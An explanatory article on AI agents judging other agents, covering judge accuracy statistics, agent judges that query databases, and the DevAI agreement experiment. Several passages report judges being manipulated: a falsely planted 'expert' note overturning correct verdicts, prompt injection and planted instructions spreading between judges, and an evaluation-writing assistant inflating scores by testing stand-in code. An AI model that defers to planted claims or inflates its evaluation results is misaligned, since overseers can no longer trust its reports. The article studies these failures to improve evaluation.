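# AI agents as judges of other agents, and evaluation tailored to individual users

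## Agents, benchmarks and judges: the terms needed

Evaluating AI agents means measuring how well AI systems carry out tasks that take many steps, such as fixing a fault in a program, settling a customer's refund or arranging a journey. It grew out of testing language models, the systems behind chatbots, which mostly meant asking a model a question and marking its reply. Agents also change files, make bookings and spend money, so somebody or something has to decide whether the result is what the user asked for. People have usually done this marking themselves or written programs to do it. In their survey of the field, *Evolutionary Perspectives on the Evaluation of LLM-Based AI Agents*, Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents to take over judging other agents, and tests fitted to individual users to join the general ones.

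### An agent and its run

Researchers have no agreed definition of an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of metrics and benchmarks, uses a spectrum with five components: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and coherence over time. The glossary definition in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) requires planning, tasks of several steps with uncertain outcomes, and action on the environment "with little to no human oversight". Zhu and colleagues distinguish agents from chatbots, which answer prompts inside a closed conversation, while agents act on websites, operating systems and other software and adapt to the results. These accounts overlap enough for a working definition: an agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and acting on files, websites or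 applications. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that, in practice, a test of an agent covers a language model together with the software that runs its tool calls and returns the results.

*AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a full example of a task in which an agent books a trip within a budget. A fictional traveller has a conference in another town, starting at 14:00 on the first day and ending at 17:00 two days later. She needs an outbound train and a hotel. She already holds a return ticket, but a timetable change has left her four minutes to change trains, and her travel rules require twelve. The agent can search, book, rebook and cancel, and new spending must not exceed 290.00. The cheapest outbound train has a connection that is too short, and a tempting first-class fare breaks the travel policy. A competent run takes 11 to 13 tool calls.

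A trajectory is the record of an agent's messages, actions and observations during one run. The environment state is the condition of files, databases or applications after the run. For the trip, it is the tickets and hotel nights held in the booking system. The two can differ. In an example from Anthropic, an agent finishes with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome depends on whether the database contains a reservation.

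In one version of the conference trip, for example, the first train booking returns the word "submitted", with a message that the operator has not yet confirmed the result. In one hidden variant the ticket exists, and an agent that books again ends up with two. In the other there is no ticket, and an agent that takes "submitted" for success sends the traveller an itinerary for a train she has no seat on. The reply is identical in both variants, so the agent has to check the list of bookings to find out whether the ticket exists.

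Zhu, Wang and colleagues ran fifteen models with downloadable weights on this task and eleven other tasks with the same twist. The models completed 70 of 180 runs when the system replied clearly, 67 of 180 when the reply was ambiguous but the operation had gone through, and 14 of 180 when the reply was ambiguous and the operation had not gone through. In 235 of the 310 runs in which the agent received the ambiguous reply, it neither successfully checked the relevant state nor successfully retried. The study included no closed models, so the strongest agents may do much better. The problem is an ordinary one, though, and *Willful Disobedience* (2026), a paper on detecting failures in agents' logs, warns that tool calls in real deployments can fail silently or return stale results.

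### Benchmarks and four ways to mark a run

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, each with a starting situation and a scoring rule, so that different systems' scores can be compared. *AGIBenchmark* has 24 tasks, from travel and purchasing to software repair. When all the information was clear from the start, the two best models completed 22 of them and three models completed none.

The marking rule can be a program that inspects the environment state. For the conference trip, the program requires exactly one valid outbound ticket, one valid return ticket and one hotel stay with breakfast within 1.5 km of the venue, all within the budget. It accepts every combination that meets these conditions. Programs are fast, cheap to run and repeatable, but they can reject a correct solution that the programmer did not foresee. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking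 task as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes another airline test, in which an agent rightly refused a customer's forbidden requests and offered a new booking instead. The customer, played by a language model, accepted and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no chance to book. If it had made the booking, its score would have dropped from 1 to 0, because the program counted any change to the database as a failure.

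Some requirements cannot be checked in a database. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business workflows, therefore adds a rubric for the agent's final reply in 30 of its cases. A rubric is a list of separate criteria for marking a piece of work; for a refund, one criterion might be whether the agent explained the resolution clearly. The trip-booking test *CRAB-Bench* (2026) also compares the booking with what the agent told the user, and fails even a valid booking if the two differ.

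A person can do the marking instead, and can notice things that nobody wrote into a rule. Human judgement has long been the standard against which researchers check other methods, but it is slow and costly, and people disagree with one another, as You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, recount. Hence the third method, the language-model judge (the literature says LLM-as-a-Judge): a model that reads a fixed packet of material and returns a verdict. You and colleagues write it as

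$$\hat{y} = J(x, C)$$

where $x$ is the work under judgement, $C$ is whatever else the judge receives, such as the task and a rubric, and $\hat{y}$ is the verdict. The formula makes the limitation easy to see. Suppose the agent on the conference trip never looks at the booking list. Its trajectory is then the same whether or not the ticket exists, so $x$ and $C$ are the same, and the judge has no basis for passing one run and failing the other. An agent judge (Agent-as-a-Judge) is the fourth method. It carries out checks of its own, such as opening the booking list, and uses the results before giving a verdict.

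Test designers often combine these methods, with a program for the tickets and a rubric for the tone of the reply.

### Measuring how good a judge is

To test a judge, researchers compare its verdicts with reference labels, which are the verdicts they treat as correct. These labels usually come from people or from a program that checks the outcome. The simplest statistic is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the judge's verdict matches the reference label, but it can be very misleading when most runs fail.

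In an invented set of 100 runs of the trip task, 10 succeeded and 90 failed. The first judge marks every run as a failure without reading it. The second reads the runs but marks some failures as successes and some successes as failures.

| 100 runs, 10 of them successful | Judge that fails everything | Judge that reads the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Successes passed (true positives, TP) | 0 | 8 |
| Failures passed (false positives, FP) | 0 | 12 |
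| Successes failed (false negatives, FN) | 10 | 2 |
| Failures failed (true negatives, TN) | 90 | 78 |
| Agreement rate | 90% | 86% |
| Precision | undefined | 40% |
| Recall | 0% | 80% |
| F1 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.46 |

The judge that reads nothing has the higher agreement rate, and it is useless: it cannot pick out a single good run. The other statistics expose it. Precision is the share of the judge's passes that deserved to pass, recall is the share of the real successes that the judge passed, and F1 combines the two:

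$$\text{agreement} = \frac{TP+TN}{TP+FP+FN+TN} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

Cohen's kappa is agreement corrected for chance. It equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance would give:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement rate. The chance rate $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the judge passed the same proportion of runs but chose them at random. The judge that reads the runs passes 20 of 100, and 10 of the 100 runs succeeded, so $p_e = 0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.74$ and $\kappa = (0.86 - 0.74)/(1 - 0.74) = 0.46$. For the judge that fails everything, $p_e$ is 0.90, the same as its observed agreement, so kappa is zero.

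These statistics can also mislead. F1 leaves out true negatives, so it depends on which verdict is called positive. If 90 of the 100 runs had succeeded, a judge that passed everything would have an F1 of 0.95 and a kappa of zero. Kappa depends on how common success is. If half the runs had succeeded and the second judge in the table had kept its error rates on successes and on failures, its kappa would be 0.67.

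In the extreme case, all the reference labels are identical and every judge gets a kappa of exactly zero, however good it is. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found this in RewardBench, a set of paired answers for testing judges, because the standard loading program always puts the better answer first. They had to shuffle the order to get a meaningful kappa. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because its labels are deliberately skewed, which causes a milder form of the same problem.

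Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, would rather average the judge's recall on successes and its recall on failures. That gives 0.50 for the judge that fails everything and 0.83 for the other. Their argument starts from what people use judges for, which is mostly comparing systems. If a judge passes a share $TPR$ of the real successes and a share $FPR$ of the real failures, then

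$$\text{measured difference} = (TPR - FPR) \times \text{true difference}$$

If two agents' true success rates differ by 10 points, they will appear about 6.7 points apart under the second judge in the table and identical under the first. This assumes that each judge errs at the same rates on both agents, which would not hold for a judge that favours one of them.

The choice of statistic can change which judge a team picks. In one real case that Collot and colleagues describe, 8.3% of 1,000 responses broke a safety rule. The first judge caught 76% of the violations and the second caught 57%, but the second raised fewer false alarms and scored higher on both agreement (0.90 against 0.85) and F1. The first judge had the higher balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75).

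An agreement figure also depends on which cases it includes. Norman and colleagues tested 21 language-model judges on MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers with human preferences, and found that kappa was 34 to 41 points below the agreement rate for every judge. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, which can explain only part of it. The best judge by kappa agreed with people 85% of the time. Using their own estimate of one third for chance agreement, that should give a kappa of about 0.77, but they report 0.51. Their agreement rate leaves out the pairs that people called a tie, which probably explains much of the remaining gap.

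### Reliability and validity

A judge is reliable if it gives the same verdict when it sees the same case again. It is valid if the verdict measures what it is meant to measure. A judge can be reliable without being valid. For example, a judge that marks every run as a failure is perfectly reliable, but its verdicts don't distinguish good runs from bad ones.

Repeating a test measures how stable a judge's verdicts are, not whether they are right. Norman and colleagues found a less contrived example of this in Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. Of the judges they tested on MT-Bench, it had the highest repeatability (0.992, where 1 is perfect) but was also the most swayed by the order in which it saw the two answers. On JudgeBench, where the labels rest on objective correctness, its repeatability was still 0.979, but its kappa against the correct answers was only 0.289.

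A judge that agrees with people is not necessarily valid either. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) requires a valid judge to keep its verdict when an edit alters only the surface of a piece of work, and to change it when a small edit alters the substance. In the trip example, rewording the itinerary should not affect the verdict, but moving the arrival from 12:50 to 14:50 should. The judges tested scored 0.945 on keeping the verdict and 0.319 on changing it. The researchers also built simple predictors that use only surface form, and these reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels in five public datasets, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. A judge could therefore match people fairly often on such data without assessing the substance of the work.

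### The two proposals

Zhu and colleagues describe the first change as a move "from human-judge to agent-judge". They write that people at first seemed the best evaluators because developers had built agents to assist people. They cite WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, as an early test that relied on human judges. That example is doubtful, since Anthropic describes WebArena as using programs to check web addresses, page contents and stored data. Zhu and colleagues explain the change by saying that agent judges can handle more work without more people, and that as agents come to surpass people in some domains, human evaluation may no longer match what the agents can do. They say researchers increasingly see using agents to evaluate other agents as necessary.

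The second change is "from general to personalized". They observe that most agents carry out fixed instructions regardless of the user, and that benchmarks contain matching tasks, such as retrieving information or booking tickets. Once companies deploy agents commercially, the agents must heed each user's preferences, profile and personal history, and benchmarks should measure how well they do so. Personalised evaluation is evaluation whose tasks, context, criteria or rankings depend on a particular user. In the general version of the conference trip, the same requirements apply to everyone: a hotel within 1.5 km, with breakfast, inside the budget. A personalised version might give the agent the traveller's past bookings and mark it down for choosing the early return train when she has always taken the late one.

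## What an agent judge is and how it reaches a verdict

The term "agent judge" has covered very different systems. In the January 2026 edition of their survey, You and colleagues noted that researchers often used "agent" loosely, and they sorted judges by autonomy. Some followed a set workflow, some chose their next step from intermediate results, and some rewrote their own criteria as they worked. The November edition has a stricter test, which requires an agent judge to carry out at least one explicit check and use the result in reaching its verdict.

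A language-model judge goes from the work and its context to a verdict in one step, $\hat{y} = J(x, C)$. An agent judge works in a loop. Its state, $s_t$, is what it has to go on at step $t$, and $s_0$ contains the work and any initial context. The judge uses the state to choose its next check, $a_t$:

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t) \qquad o_t = \Omega(a_t)$$

The update $u$ adds this result to the state, and the judge can then choose another check:

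$$s_{t+1} = u(s_t, a_t, o_t)$$

When the judge stops, at step $T$, the function $g$ turns the accumulated state into a verdict:

$$\hat{y} = g(s_T)$$

If $T = 0$, the judge makes no checks and is the same as a language-model judge, with a verdict $g(s_0)$ that depends only on the work and the initial context.

### One database record, two judges

Suppose a company asks an agent to correct a customer's address from 14 Mill Road to 41 Mill Road. The agent sends an update command for customer number 4471, the database tool returns "command executed", and the agent reports that it has corrected the record. The tool returns the same message whether the command changed the right record, the wrong record or none.

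A language-model judge receives the task, the trajectory and the report. Nothing in them shows whose number 4471 is or what the record now contains, so, as with the unconfirmed train ticket, the judge cannot tell success from failure. An agent judge can query the database:

| Step | Check, $a_t$ | Result, $o_t$ | What the judge now knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Look up the customer by name | Number 4417, 14 Mill Road | The record is unchanged |
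| 1 | Look up number 4471 | Another customer, now at 41 Mill Road | The agent changed the wrong record |

The judge stops at $T = 2$ and fails the run. It can also say which record needs repair.

A fuller packet would solve some of these problems without an agent judge. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a study of customer-support agents, a judge that saw only the outcome had a false-alarm rate of 0.330, even though its instructions said that not seeing the steps was not evidence of failure. A second judge received every step. The steps would show a judge what the agent did, but in the address example they don't include the final record.

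An agent judge needs a database to query, but the run it is judging may have ended weeks ago. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a test set for agent judges, replays the recorded actions in a fresh environment so that the judge can inspect the files or database as the agent left them. The researchers had to drop office-software tasks whose final state varied between replays.

An agent judge can find the right evidence and still disregard it in its verdict. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge checking whether an agent had moved 200 rows into a new database. The judge queried the database, confirmed all 200 rows and passed the run. The researchers then added a note to the judge's instructions, falsely claiming that a domain expert had already found some requirements unmet. This time the judge confirmed the same 200 rows but deferred to the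 expert and failed the run.

Across four judge models and five datasets, notes like this overturned up to 40% of previously correct verdicts. In most of the reversals by the two Claude models (67% and 75%), the judge stated the right conclusion and then overrode it. These judges mostly failed at $g$, the step from evidence to verdict, which another query won't fix. The smaller models more often invented support for the note or stopped at the first sign that agreed with it. For one Claude judge, a one-line instruction not to defer to earlier verdicts cut harmful reversals from 18% to 5%, but it also cut the cases in which a note corrected a wrong verdict from 30% to 12%.

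### Which systems count

Suppose five copies of a model read the report on the address change and vote. This is not an agent judge by the survey's definition, because counting overall verdicts is not a check. Voting can reduce random variation between runs, but it can't supply the record that all five copies lack.

Giving the copies different persona names, such as "auditor" and "customer service manager", doesn't change this if each still gives an overall score. It would count if each verified something different, for example if one checked the customer's address and another checked that no other record had changed.

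A fixed test script counts if a judge uses its output to reach the verdict. The judge may have no say in what the script tests, so an agent judge in this sense need not be autonomous at all. A script that decides the outcome alone is just a program, like those that check the bookings in the conference trip.

A debate also meets the definition if the judges respond to each other's reasons, whether or not they have different personas. *When AIs Judge AIs* (Yu, 2025) describes CourtEval, in which one model gives a score, a second criticizes the score, a third defends the work, and the first then revises its score. In ChatEval, another debate system, debate helped less when all the judges had the same persona.

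The debate case shows that the definition covers two rather different kinds of judge, those that obtain new evidence and those that re-examine the evidence they already have. A debate might lead a judge to notice a line in the trajectory that it had overlooked, but three models arguing about the Mill Road report still can't find out what is in the database. The main argument for agent judges, that the packet may lack the decisive fact, therefore supports only judges that obtain new evidence.

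### Four mechanisms, and the errors they bring

You and colleagues group the methods of agent judges under tools, planning, memory and cooperation between several judges. One system can use all four.

Tools let the judge run code, search the web, query a database or look at a screen. The survey counted 60 uses of tool types across 34 tool-using judges. Running code was the most common, with 17. Of the four mechanisms, only tools bring in facts from outside the judging system, but the judge may consult a weak source or misread a result. A judge that opens files and web pages may also be exposed to prompt injection, which is text planted to redirect the model that reads it. A judge with permission to change the database can damage the data it is inspecting.

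Agent judges seem to benefit more reliably from extra checks than from longer reasoning. When Shi and colleagues let one judge model take more turns with its tools, its scores rose on every type of task they tried, with most of the gain coming from the first few extra turns. Another model, GPT-5 mini, had an overall F1 of 72.4 at low reasoning effort, 76.0 at medium and 73.8 at high.

When planning, the judge decides what to check and how. For the address change, a good plan would cover the customer's new address, the rest of the customer's record and the records of other customers. If the plan covered only the new address, even a careful investigation would miss an agent that corrected the address but deleted the phone number. A system that plans checks without carrying them out is not an agent judge.

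Memory carries findings from one step or case to the next. A judge of a long run might store the files it has already inspected, and some judges keep a collection of past failures to look for in new cases. Memory also carries mistakes forward. If the judge wrongly records at step 2 that number 4471 belongs to the right customer, every later step builds on that error. The first system called Agent-as-a-Judge was tested by its developers on the DevAI programming tasks. You et al. treat its memory as a cautionary example because removing components one at a time suggested that memory brought little benefit and might spread errors.

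Several judges can cooperate in sequence, in parallel or by replying to one another. In sequence, one judge might extract the claims from a report and the next might verify them. This makes the verdict easy to trace, but if the first judge misses a claim, the next won't check it. Judges working in parallel stay independent until a rule combines their findings, so the verdict depends partly on that rule. Judges who reply to one another can expose a hidden assumption, but they can also persuade a correct minority to change its view. The survey warns that unsafe reasoning or planted instructions can spread from judge to judge through the text they share.

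### When the judge chooses its checks

A judge can fix its checks in advance, fit them to the case before it starts, or revise them as evidence arrives. A judge with fixed checks would run the same queries after every database task. If it fitted them to the case, it would read the Mill Road task first and decide to look up that customer. In the table above, the judge revised its checks. Its first query showed an unchanged record, so it looked up number 4471.

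A judge that can revise its checks during an evaluation can follow up a problem that nobody foresaw, but its scores are harder to compare. If it examines one agent's run with two queries and another's with twenty, the second agent may fail only because the judge looked harder. The judge also decides when to stop and may stop too soon. Fixed checks are the same for every agent, but they also miss the same kinds of problems in each one.

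A sensible compromise is to write checks for each task and apply the same checks to every answer to that task. *Mind2Web 2* (Gou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this for 130 web-research tasks, such as finding five pieces of IKEA furniture within a budget. The answers can be long, and the correct ones change with the shop's stock and prices, so a stored answer would soon be out of date. The task's requirements stay the same, and the researchers wrote them as a tree.

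The leaves of the tree are simple yes-or-no checks, scored 1 or 0. One part of the judge extracts names, prices and links from the answer. Another verifies each claim, where necessary against a screenshot of the cited page. The scores then pass up the tree. For a node $v$ with critical children $K(v)$ and non-critical children $N(v)$, the score is

$$s(v) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s(u) < 1 \text{ for any } u \in K(v) \\[4pt] \dfrac{1}{|N(v)|}\displaystyle\sum_{u \in N(v)} s(u) & \text{if every } u \in K(v) \text{ scores 1 and } N(v) \text{ is not empty} \\[4pt] 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

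A critical child is a requirement that the answer must meet, and a non-critical child adds partial credit. In the furniture task, the budget is critical and the five items are not. If three of the five items are right, the score is 0.6 when the total is within budget and 0 when it is over. The checks for a single item, such as the wardrobe, are all critical, so a wardrobe that fails any of them scores 0. Some nodes are also sequential. When the task is to find a paper and then its first author's email address, the judge checks the address only if the paper is right.

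The average tree has 50 nodes and the largest has 603. A model drafted the judging script for each task, and people then corrected it in two stages. Building the whole benchmark took at least 1,000 hours of human work, so this method moves much of the human effort from marking answers to writing the checks.

To test the scripts, the researchers asked a person to repeat 720 leaf checks on 30 answers. The person and the judge disagreed on 35. An experienced developer of the judges reviewed the disagreements and attributed 27 to the person, one to conflicting sources and seven to the judge, which gives the judge a correctness rate of 99.03%. But the developer was not neutral, and nobody reviewed the checks on which the person and the judge agreed, so shared mistakes would have gone unnoticed. Because each answer gets many checks, the judge's seven errors could also mean that nearly a quarter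 of the answers had at least one marking mistake, though a single wrong leaf doesn't always change the final score much.

### A judge that creates the situation

All the judges described so far examine behaviour that has already happened, so they can't assess behaviour that never occurred. A game designer may want to know how a character responds to a broken promise, but in an ordinary session perhaps nobody breaks one.

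In *Online Agent-as-a-Judge*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) put the judge inside a life simulation, where it played one member of a family of five. It had 32 criteria, including speaking suitably to a grandparent and handling insults. For each criterion, the judge inspected the scene, planned a situation, created it through ordinary dialogue and action, observed the response, and either gave a verdict or tried again. For example, to test whether a character keeps its word, the judge could ask for a coffee and check that the character fetched one, since agreeing to do so was not enough to pass.

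The researchers compared the agent judge with two judges that used the same model and verdict rules but could only study recorded sessions. One read the record of each session in a single pass, and the other could search it.

| | Reads the record | Searches the record | Creates situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases with a pass or fail verdict | 56% | 54% | 92% |
| The same, for conflict and broken norms | 19% | 22% | 100% |
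| Agreement with human labels | 33% | 40% | 70% |

The agreement figures count "insufficient evidence" as a mismatch, so a judge that often abstains scores badly. Dividing agreement by coverage gives a rough estimate of how often each judge was right when it gave a verdict: 59%, 74% and 76%. By that estimate, the online judge was hardly more accurate than the one that searched the record, but it had enough evidence to give a verdict more often, as Ryu and colleagues intended. It still did poorly on the characters' memory, where it matched the human label only a third of the time.

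An active judge can also give away the answer. Suppose the test is whether a parent will stop a child from picking up a kitchen knife. If the judge says the knife is dangerous, it has done what the parent was supposed to do. It should mention only that the child is reaching for the knife. A separate model call reviews each planned intervention and rejects those that reveal the expected response. Even with this safeguard, the results show how a character behaves when the judge provokes it, which may be a poor guide to how often such problems arise in normal play.

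### Agents that write the evaluation

In all these designs, someone other than the judge supplies the criteria. Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, asked whether an agent could also decide what to measure and write the program that measures it. Their test set, AgentEvalBench, contains 20 agents, including a trip planner and a medical document processor. Each comes with five test scenarios and two evaluation requests. One request simply asks for the agent to be evaluated, and the other names something to measure, such as whether the agent extracted medical terms correctly.

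The main score, Eval@1, is the share of the 40 requests for which the evaluation program runs on the first attempt and gives meaningful results. Programs that return all zeros or run on invented data fail. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5, a coding assistant that planned the evaluation before writing it succeeded on 30% of the requests. EvalAgent, the researchers' own system, adds evaluation instructions, reusable code and current software documentation, and succeeded on 65%. The documentation mattered most, and without it EvalAgent's score fell to 20%. A simpler assistant that saw only the agents' source code, not records of their runs, reached 60%, but Zhou and colleagues say that some of its programs inflated this figure by testing stand-in code instead of the agents' real behaviour.

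The unaided assistant that planned first produced an average of 12 metrics per agent, and its programs often did not do what its plans described. One plan called for expert review on a five-point scale, but the program checked for keywords. Its program for the trip planner searched itineraries for a list of action verbs, so the sentence "the museum was closed" scored as well as a detailed plan for a visit.

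Three experts preferred EvalAgent's evaluations to those of the plan-first assistant in 79.5% of comparisons. An agent judge that inspected the same plans and programs agreed with the majority of experts on the overall winner in 39 of 40 cases. But the majority favored EvalAgent in roughly nine cases out of ten, so a judge that always named EvalAgent would have agreed with them almost as often. The agent judge agreed with the experts on which plan was better in only half the cases.

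## Agreement with human judges: the DevAI experiment

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term in its title and tested the idea against human experts. Three experts marked the work of three coding agents, and then an agent judge and a language-model judge marked the same work. The agent judge agreed with the experts' joint verdicts about 90% of the time, and the language-model judge about 70%. All the models are now well out of date, but the experiment is still worth following closely because readers can work out from its published figures how much of that 90% chance agreement could explain, and because the experts described how each of them did the marking.

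### Linked requirements

The researchers built DevAI, a benchmark of 55 tasks in which an agent has to write a small AI program. Each task consists of a request in plain language, a list of requirements that the agent either meets or doesn't, and some optional preferences, such as a user-friendly interface. The tasks include 365 requirements and 125 preferences in total.

Many of the requirements depend on others. One task asks for a program that recognises emotions in recorded speech:

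| No. | Requirement | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Load a named set of speech recordings | none |
| 1 | Remove noise and normalise the audio | 0 |
| 2 | Extract acoustic features from the audio | 0, 1 |
| 3 | Build the specified kind of neural network | none |
| 4 | Save the recognition accuracy | 2, 3 |
| 5 | Save a chart of which emotions the program confuses | 2, 3, 4 |
| 6 | Provide a local service to which users can upload audio | 2, 3 |

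Zhuge and colleagues scored the requirements in two ways. The first treats each one separately. The second gives credit for a requirement only if the agent also met everything it depends on. Suppose an agent does the whole speech task except for cleaning up the audio. Under the first method, it meets six of the seven requirements. Under the second, it meets only two, because it also loses credit for requirements 2, 4, 5 and 6, which depend on the missing step.

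The three coding agents were MetaGPT, GPT-Pilot and OpenHands, all popular open-source systems at the time. Each ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and had 30 minutes per task. The experts' joint verdicts were:

| | MetaGPT | GPT-Pilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements met, taken separately | 22.1% | 44.8% | 42.9% |
| Requirements met, with dependencies | 6.6% | 29.0% | 28.7% |
| Whole tasks completed | 0 of 55 | 1 of 55 | 1 of 55 |

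Judged by the requirements they met, MetaGPT was much weaker than the other two agents. Counting only completed tasks would have shown almost no difference between the three.

### Eight modules, of which five survived

The researchers modelled their judge on the way people check a software project, and at first gave it eight modules:

- Graph maps the project's files and the links between them.
- Locate finds the file that a requirement refers to.
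- Read opens it, whether it contains code, text, an image or a video.
- Search looks for relevant snippets elsewhere in the code.
- Retrieve extracts relevant passages from long texts, chiefly the trajectory.
- Ask gives the requirement and the collected evidence to a language model, which answers "satisfied" or "unsatisfied" with a short reason.
- Memory stores earlier verdicts.
- Planning chooses what to do next.

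For requirement 5 of the speech task, the judge would find and open the chart image and check the trajectory for errors in the run that produced it. None of the modules runs the agent's program.

To see which modules helped, the researchers added them one after another and measured agreement with the experts on OpenHands's work.

| Module added | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Ask | 65.0% |
| Graph | 76.0% |
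| Read | 82.2% |
| Locate | 90.4% |
| Search (then removed) | 86.1% |
| Retrieve | 90.2% |
| Planning | 88.5% |
| Memory | 88.0% |

Nearly all the improvement came from giving the model the right file. This fits the argument for judges that obtain new evidence, since the same model gave the verdict throughout. However, the gain from each component depends on the order in which the components were added, so the table can't show that Locate adds eight points in general.

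Search probably failed because the programs were so small that a model could usually read all of the code at once, so picking out snippets helped little. A better search method raised the figure only to 87.7%. Zhuge and colleagues found planning unstable and thought it left the judge with inconsistent evidence. They had expected memory to help with linked requirements, but suspected that it made the judge too generous. After passing the audio clean-up, for instance, the judge might be more likely to pass the steps that depended on it.

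They dropped all three and kept Graph, Locate, Read, Retrieve and Ask. Retrieve made no difference on OpenHands but raised agreement on GPT-Pilot from 83.9% to 86.6%. The evidence against planning and memory is weak. Planning changed the total by six verdicts and memory by another two, out of more than 360, in one design built on one 2024 model. Without planning, the judge follows much the same steps for every requirement, so it has little of the autonomy its name suggests.

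The researchers chose the modules based on agreement with the human judges on OpenHands's work, then reported agreement on that same work. This probably inflated the result only slightly, because there were so few designs to choose from, but a new set of tasks would have been a better test.

The judge used the same model as the coding agents, so it may have favoured work resembling its own. Zhuge and colleagues (2025) tried other models in the judge for the conference version of the paper. Agreement was 87.8% with a Llama model, 88.7% with a Qwen model and about 93% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the result doesn't depend on a shared model.

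### How three experts produced one answer

The three human judges co-wrote the paper, and each had more than five years' experience in AI research and development. They could see the finished files, the trajectories and the coding agents' own source code. In the first round they discussed basic standards but had few instructions, because the researchers wanted to capture how ordinary human marking varies. This round took them 16.5, 19.5 and 22 hours, 58 in total.

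Any two of the three human evaluators disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of the requirements, depending on the pair and the coding agent. The evaluators then met and debated their reasons until they agreed on a verdict for every requirement, which took another 28.5 person-hours. These consensus verdicts became the reference labels for all the judges. The researchers trusted any verdict that had been unanimous in the first round, so the debate would not have corrected a mistake that all three evaluators had made.

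The table gives each judge's agreement with the consensus. The people appear under the code names that the paper uses.

| | MetaGPT | GPT-Pilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge, no trajectories | 84.2% | 65.3% | 60.4% |
| Language-model judge, with trajectories | 68.9% | 71.9% | 70.8% |
| Agent judge, no trajectories | 88.5% | 83.9% | 90.4% |
| Agent judge, with trajectories | 92.1% | 86.6% | 90.2% |
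| Person 231a | 92.1% | 87.4% | 89.1% |
| Person 38bb | 92.6% | 91.0% | 89.9% |
| Person cn9o | 83.3% | 76.2% | 78.2% |
| Average of the three people | 89.3% | 84.9% | 85.7% |
| Majority vote of the three | 95.1% | 94.0% | 94.3% |

(The paper's running text credits the agent judge with 92.07% on OpenHands, but in its table that figure belongs to MetaGPT.)

The agent judge beat the average human judge in four of its six comparisons. It beat the best human judge only on OpenHands, and it never beat the majority vote. Without trajectories, it beat the average human judge only on OpenHands. The setting without trajectories may be more realistic, since Zhuge and colleagues collected the trajectories carefully by hand and describe such data as nearly inaccessible in practice.

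The evaluator cn9o also pulls the human average down considerably. The other two people averaged 92.4%, 89.2% and 89.5% on the three agents, and even with trajectories the agent judge scored below those averages on MetaGPT and GPT-Pilot. On OpenHands it beat the best person by only one or two requirements, which is well within the margin of error. For a figure near 90% on this many requirements, that margin is about three points either way, and more if the judge's mistakes cluster within tasks. The agent judge's lead over the language-model judge is much larger, at 110 requirements on OpenHands without trajectories.

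The comparison is unfair to the agent judge in one respect, because the three people took part in the debate and the consensus reflects their opinions. The majority vote benefits even more, since two people who agreed at the start would often have persuaded the third. The agent judge had no influence on the consensus, yet its judgments matched it about as closely as a typical participant's did.

### How much of the agreement is chance

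MetaGPT met only 22.1% of the requirements, so a judge that always answered "not met" would agree with the consensus on its work 77.9% of the time. The language-model judge with trajectories agreed only 68.9% of the time. Always answering "not met" would score 55% on GPT-Pilot and 57% on OpenHands.

Zhuge and colleagues recognised this problem and also plotted precision against recall. They did not report Cohen's kappa, but their figures are enough to derive it. For OpenHands without trajectories, the consensus passed 42.89% of the requirements, the agent judge 42.62% and the language-model judge 11.47%. For the agent judge,

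$$p_e = 0.4289 \times 0.4262 + 0.5711 \times 0.5738 = 0.5105$$

$$\kappa = \frac{0.9044 - 0.5105}{1 - 0.5105} \approx 0.80$$

and for the language-model judge,

$$p_e = 0.4289 \times 0.1147 + 0.5711 \times 0.8853 = 0.5548$$

$$\kappa = \frac{0.6038 - 0.5548}{1 - 0.5548} \approx 0.11$$

Once agreement is corrected for chance, the 30-point gap separates a good judge from a nearly useless one. The individual verdicts can be reconstructed from the same rates, which fit a total of 366 requirements, one more than the paper states.

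| OpenHands, no trajectories (derived) | Agent judge | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Met, and the judge passed it | 139 | 27 |
| Not met, but the judge passed it | 17 | 15 |
| Met, but the judge failed it | 18 | 130 |
| Not met, and the judge failed it | 192 | 194 |
| Precision | 89% | 64% |
| Recall | 89% | 17% |

The two judges were about equally good at rejecting bad work, but the language-model judge also rejected 130 of the 157 requirements that OpenHands had met, probably because it had not found the evidence for them.

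The same calculation gives the agent judge a kappa of 0.68 on both MetaGPT and GPT-Pilot, compared with 0.52 and 0.25, respectively, for the language-model judge. On MetaGPT, adding trajectories cut the language-model judge's kappa from 0.52 to 0.18, so extra material can reduce agreement with human judges when nothing selects the relevant part.

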